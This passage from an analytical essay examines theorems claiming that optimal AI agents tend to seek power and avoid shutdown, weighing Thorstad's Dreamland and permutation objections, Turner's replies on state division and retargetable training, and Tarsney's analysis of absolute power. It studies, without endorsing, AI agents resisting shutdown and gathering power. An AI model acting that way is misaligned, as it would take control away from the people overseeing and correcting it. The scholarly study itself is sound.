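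| 10 | 10 to 2 | 0.909 | 76.5% |

A different addition removes the tendency altogether. Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective* quotes an example of a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, two different sequences of actions never lead to the same state.

We can add such a record to the eight-state example. Suppose the machine has three buttons, and the state lists every button pressed so far, even while the machine is off. After N presses the process stops and the agent stays where it is. Off and R-in now each have three possible next states, each of those has three more, and so on. Swapping the two trees branch by branch turns each into the other. The earlier majority therefore becomes an even split of every orbit between off and R-in, even though the record changes nothing else in the environment.

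### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad uses this dependence to build a dilemma. He replaces off with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. Within it, the agent can go from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so by Proposition 6.9 entering it tends to be optimal over going left or right, at every discount rate. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay put in each of them, with one state matching R-in and two matching R-top and R-bottom.

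Turner and colleagues could accept this conclusion, but Thorstad argues that the threat would then be easy to remove. Agents that tend to avoid shutdown would still tend to go and count sheep, so designers would only need to teach them about Dreamland.

Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise the Dreamland states as near duplicates and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If an agent treats a large network much as it would treat a single shutdown state, its choice does not depend on the number of states. We can then infer little about whether the agent will avoid the off state from the fact that it is only one state.

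Accepting the conclusion seems less of a problem than he suggests. In his set-up, only Dreamland has sheep counts, but an agent in the right room could presumably count sheep too. Suppose there are N possible counts and the states record them everywhere. The agent can then settle in N states in Dreamland and 2N in the right room, so the right room wins by 2 to 1 again. The same goes for the coloured lamp if the agent can set it in either room. To attract most agents, Dreamland's states must differ from one another in ways that states elsewhere do not, which is harder to achieve in a bigger environment.

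The other side of the dilemma is more serious. Take the three-state Dreamland, which makes ten states in all. Suppose the agent gives the three Dreamland states one shared reward, and this reward and the other seven are independent and uniform. Each Dreamland state then has a POWER of 1/2, the same as off, and R-bottom has 2/3.

The orbit of this distribution has 120 elements, one for each set of three states that could share a reward. In 21 of them, exactly two of the three states are in Dreamland, which makes its states tie with R-bottom. Dreamland has more POWER in 98 others. R-bottom has more POWER only under the original distribution, so it loses the vote 98 to 1, even though that distribution is the one belief defended in the reply.

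A defender could plausibly add that goals usually concern the outside world, so agents will distinguish states of the world more sharply than they distinguish sheep counts. But this assumption about goals, not the number of states, would then explain why agents avoid shutdown.

### Which differences should count

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues against an objection he once accepted, that the division into states is arbitrary. A trained policy takes an input, such as a camera image or a game screen, and returns an action. Designers fix the possible inputs and actions when they build the agent. If the next input depends only on the current input and action, then the states and transition probabilities are facts about the agent and its task.

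On this view, the claim that a single death in Pac-Man is really "5 googolplex" different states can be checked against the agent's input, and it is false. The post concedes that if the claim were true, optimal policies "really would tend to 'die' immediately".

This makes the count objective, but it still depends on a choice, now made by the designers. There are three shutdown states if the machine's final input shows the colour of the lamp, but only one if the lamp is out of view. Two machines that can affect their surroundings in all the same ways may therefore get opposite results in the vote.

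Another reply is that states should record only differences an agent could care about. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a reward function can assign any numbers to any states, and so some reward functions depend on the lamp. An agent might also care about how it behaves, and Tarsney considers one with an aversion to power-seeking as such. To express that aversion as a reward on states, the states must record what the agent has done. A complete record of its actions has the same effect as the unread blog, which is a draw in every orbit.

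The reply must therefore refer to differences that agents are *likely* to care about. Building this into the formalism by allowing only reward functions that give off-1, off-2 and off-3 the same reward does not restore the old majority. Suppose the other eight states have eight different rewards. Only the shutdown reward occurs three times, so every allowed permutation leaves it on the shutdown states. If it is the highest reward, shutdown wins all 40,320 votes, and if it is the lowest, the right room wins them all. So neither is ≥most the other.

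Recovering the 2 to 1 vote requires treating the three shutdown states as a single unit and permuting rewards among units. The reply therefore adds a new input to the formalism, a grouping that specifies which states count as one unit.

We cannot derive this grouping from the transition probabilities. R-in, R-top and R-bottom all have the same possible next states, so merging states on that basis would leave the right room with one place to settle, and its vote against off would be a draw. The grouping has to come from some knowledge of what agents value, although the relation was supposed to compare states without that knowledge.

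### Votes from values the agent does not have

Thorstad's other main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the states. He calls talk of permuted values "motivationally inert" because it gives little or no direct information about what the agent will do. His example is an agent that shuts itself down because it values off at 3, L-top and L-bottom at 2, R-top and R-bottom at 1, and the other three states at 0.

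Its values have 8!/(2! × 2! × 3!) = 1,680 distinct permutations, because there are two 2s, two 1s and three 0s. Off has more POWER than R-bottom in the 210 permutations (one in eight) where it receives the 3, and in another 260 where it has a 2 or a 1 and both R-top and R-bottom have less. R-bottom has more in 1,020, and the remaining 190 are ties. R-bottom therefore wins the vote by 1,020 to 470, but the agent still shuts down because it acts on only one of the 1,680 permutations.

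Thorstad correctly defines the relation in terms of permutations, but then mistakenly states his objection as one about "most involutions" of the agent's values. The orbit contains the results of all permutations, not just involutions. Involutions appear in the theorems' condition that one set of options contains a copy of another, and in the proof, which uses a single involution to pair off the votes.

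Counting only involutions would change the result of the vote. Eight states have 764 involutions, including the one that moves nothing. If only off has a reward, 232 involutions leave the reward there and 76 move it to each of the other seven states. Off would then beat R-bottom by 232 to 152, whereas R-bottom wins the actual vote 2 to 1. The objection still holds after this correction, because the agent does not act on permuted values of any kind.

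The vote may be about agents that could easily have existed instead, which Thorstad considers the most natural reading. On this reading, a slightly different design or training environment could have given the agent one of the other 1,679 versions of its reward function, so its wish to shut down was a matter of luck.

He answers with an example from his own life. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Different parents, genes and schooling would not easily have swapped those two values. If we add the options of blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, the share of permutations that favour a crime rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. Likewise, a capable system with reasonably good training might quite reliably learn that shutting down is better than doing grave harm.

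The example shows that a majority of permuted values need not be a majority of likely agents. It is less clear how far this point extends. Everyone's upbringing bears on robbery, but an agent's training may have no bearing on whether R-top or R-bottom is better, in which case the permuted versions could easily have come about. Krakovna and Kramar try to separate the two kinds of case by considering only goals that fit the training.

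The definition gives every version equal weight, but how likely each one is depends on one's prior over goals. To overturn a majority of n to one, the versions that favour the minority option must be, on average, more than n times as probable as those that favour the majority option. In the orbit of Thorstad's example, off is more likely to be ahead than R-bottom if the versions that favour off are, on average, more than 1,020/470, or about 2.2, times as probable as those that favour R-bottom. A designer who aims for one version and usually achieves it creates a much larger difference in probability than this. Someone who knows nothing about the designer's aims may see no reason to treat either group's versions as more probable on average.

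### Designers and training

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. But they add that we have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They still worry that the acceptable elements of an orbit may be hard to specify.

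The count does not measure that difficulty. A reward of 1 on off and 0 elsewhere is only one of eight elements in its orbit, but it is very easy to write down. Writing a suitable reward becomes harder when the machine must also do a job. If it should work in R-top on some days and shut itself down on others, no single list of eight rewards will reliably produce both. The designers would need additional states that record what people want that day, and suitable rewards for all of them. The relation does not show how often designers get this wrong, which is an empirical question.

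They also say that their results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal, though the authors expect their main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

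They also don't claim to know when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others. Tarsney gives an example where nobody loses any. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so deferential that they would go along with whatever any one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. He suggests that power becomes scarce when people want different things and won't give way.

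Turner and Tadepalli base their argument on retargetable training, in which permuting the rewards redirects the resulting agent. This gives permuted reward functions a practical meaning, since each one corresponds to what the same process would have produced if a designer had entered different numbers. That meaning holds regardless of what the finished agent values.

The example of the old lady is compatible with the theorem. If Thorstad is right about himself, no realistic change to his upbringing would have swapped the values of helping and robbing, so his upbringing is not retargetable between them and the theorem does not apply. A learning algorithm that reads its rewards from a table is retargetable, because anyone with access to the table can swap two entries. Much of the disagreement is about whether a given training process is more like Thorstad's upbringing or more like this algorithm.

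Even for the algorithm with a table, drawing conclusions about the agent's goals requires a further step. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different reward settings would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change what that person cares about. They call this speculation, and warn in a footnote that a trained agent need not pursue the reward it was trained on.

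They also list cases where their results do not apply or should not cause alarm. A system may share human interests, such as a robot mapmaker that people want to protect itself from deactivation. A decision procedure may not be retargetable, or may be retargetable only over immediate actions and not over final outcomes. They consider this last kind less worrying but also less useful.

### When a ranking predicts behaviour

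Tarsney addresses Thorstad's earlier critique in the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and defends part of the claim that agents tend to pursue power. Tarsney's permutation-invariant distributions represent ignorance about an agent's final goals. He does not argue that real agents' goals are random, and he allows that future agents may predictably have goals that make them uninterested in power. Even under ignorance, a ranking by power can help predict an agent's choice only if it ranks the options the agent actually has.

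He expects the results to be most informative about agents with a real chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than that, whatever it wants. Nobody is likely to have such complete power, but small changes in what an agent can bring about change its expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

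In a decision process, the counterpart of absolute power is a hub from which the agent can move to any state in one step and then stay in that state. The hub has at least as much POWER as every other state under every reward function, so the ranking is unanimous. Neither of the main objections affects it. The ranking already holds under the agent's own values, so it doesn't depend on permuted ones. Dividing the "off" state into three also makes no difference, as long as the agent can reach all three from the hub.

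Even so, an agent may have good reason not to go there. Suppose it can have its second-best outcome for certain, or make a bid for absolute power that leads to its best outcome if it succeeds and its worst if it fails. If the best outcome has a utility of 1, the second-best u and the worst 0, the agent makes the bid only if its chance of success is greater than u. An 11% chance is enough when u is 0.1, but even a 94% chance is too low when u is 0.95. To predict the agent's choice, we need to know its chance of success and how content it would be without the extra power.

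Tarsney makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has serious drawbacks. He also describes a world much like ours, where many agents compete and even the strongest cannot hope for anything close to absolute power. Pursuing power there usually carries great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He thinks the general tendency may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents in that world will do.
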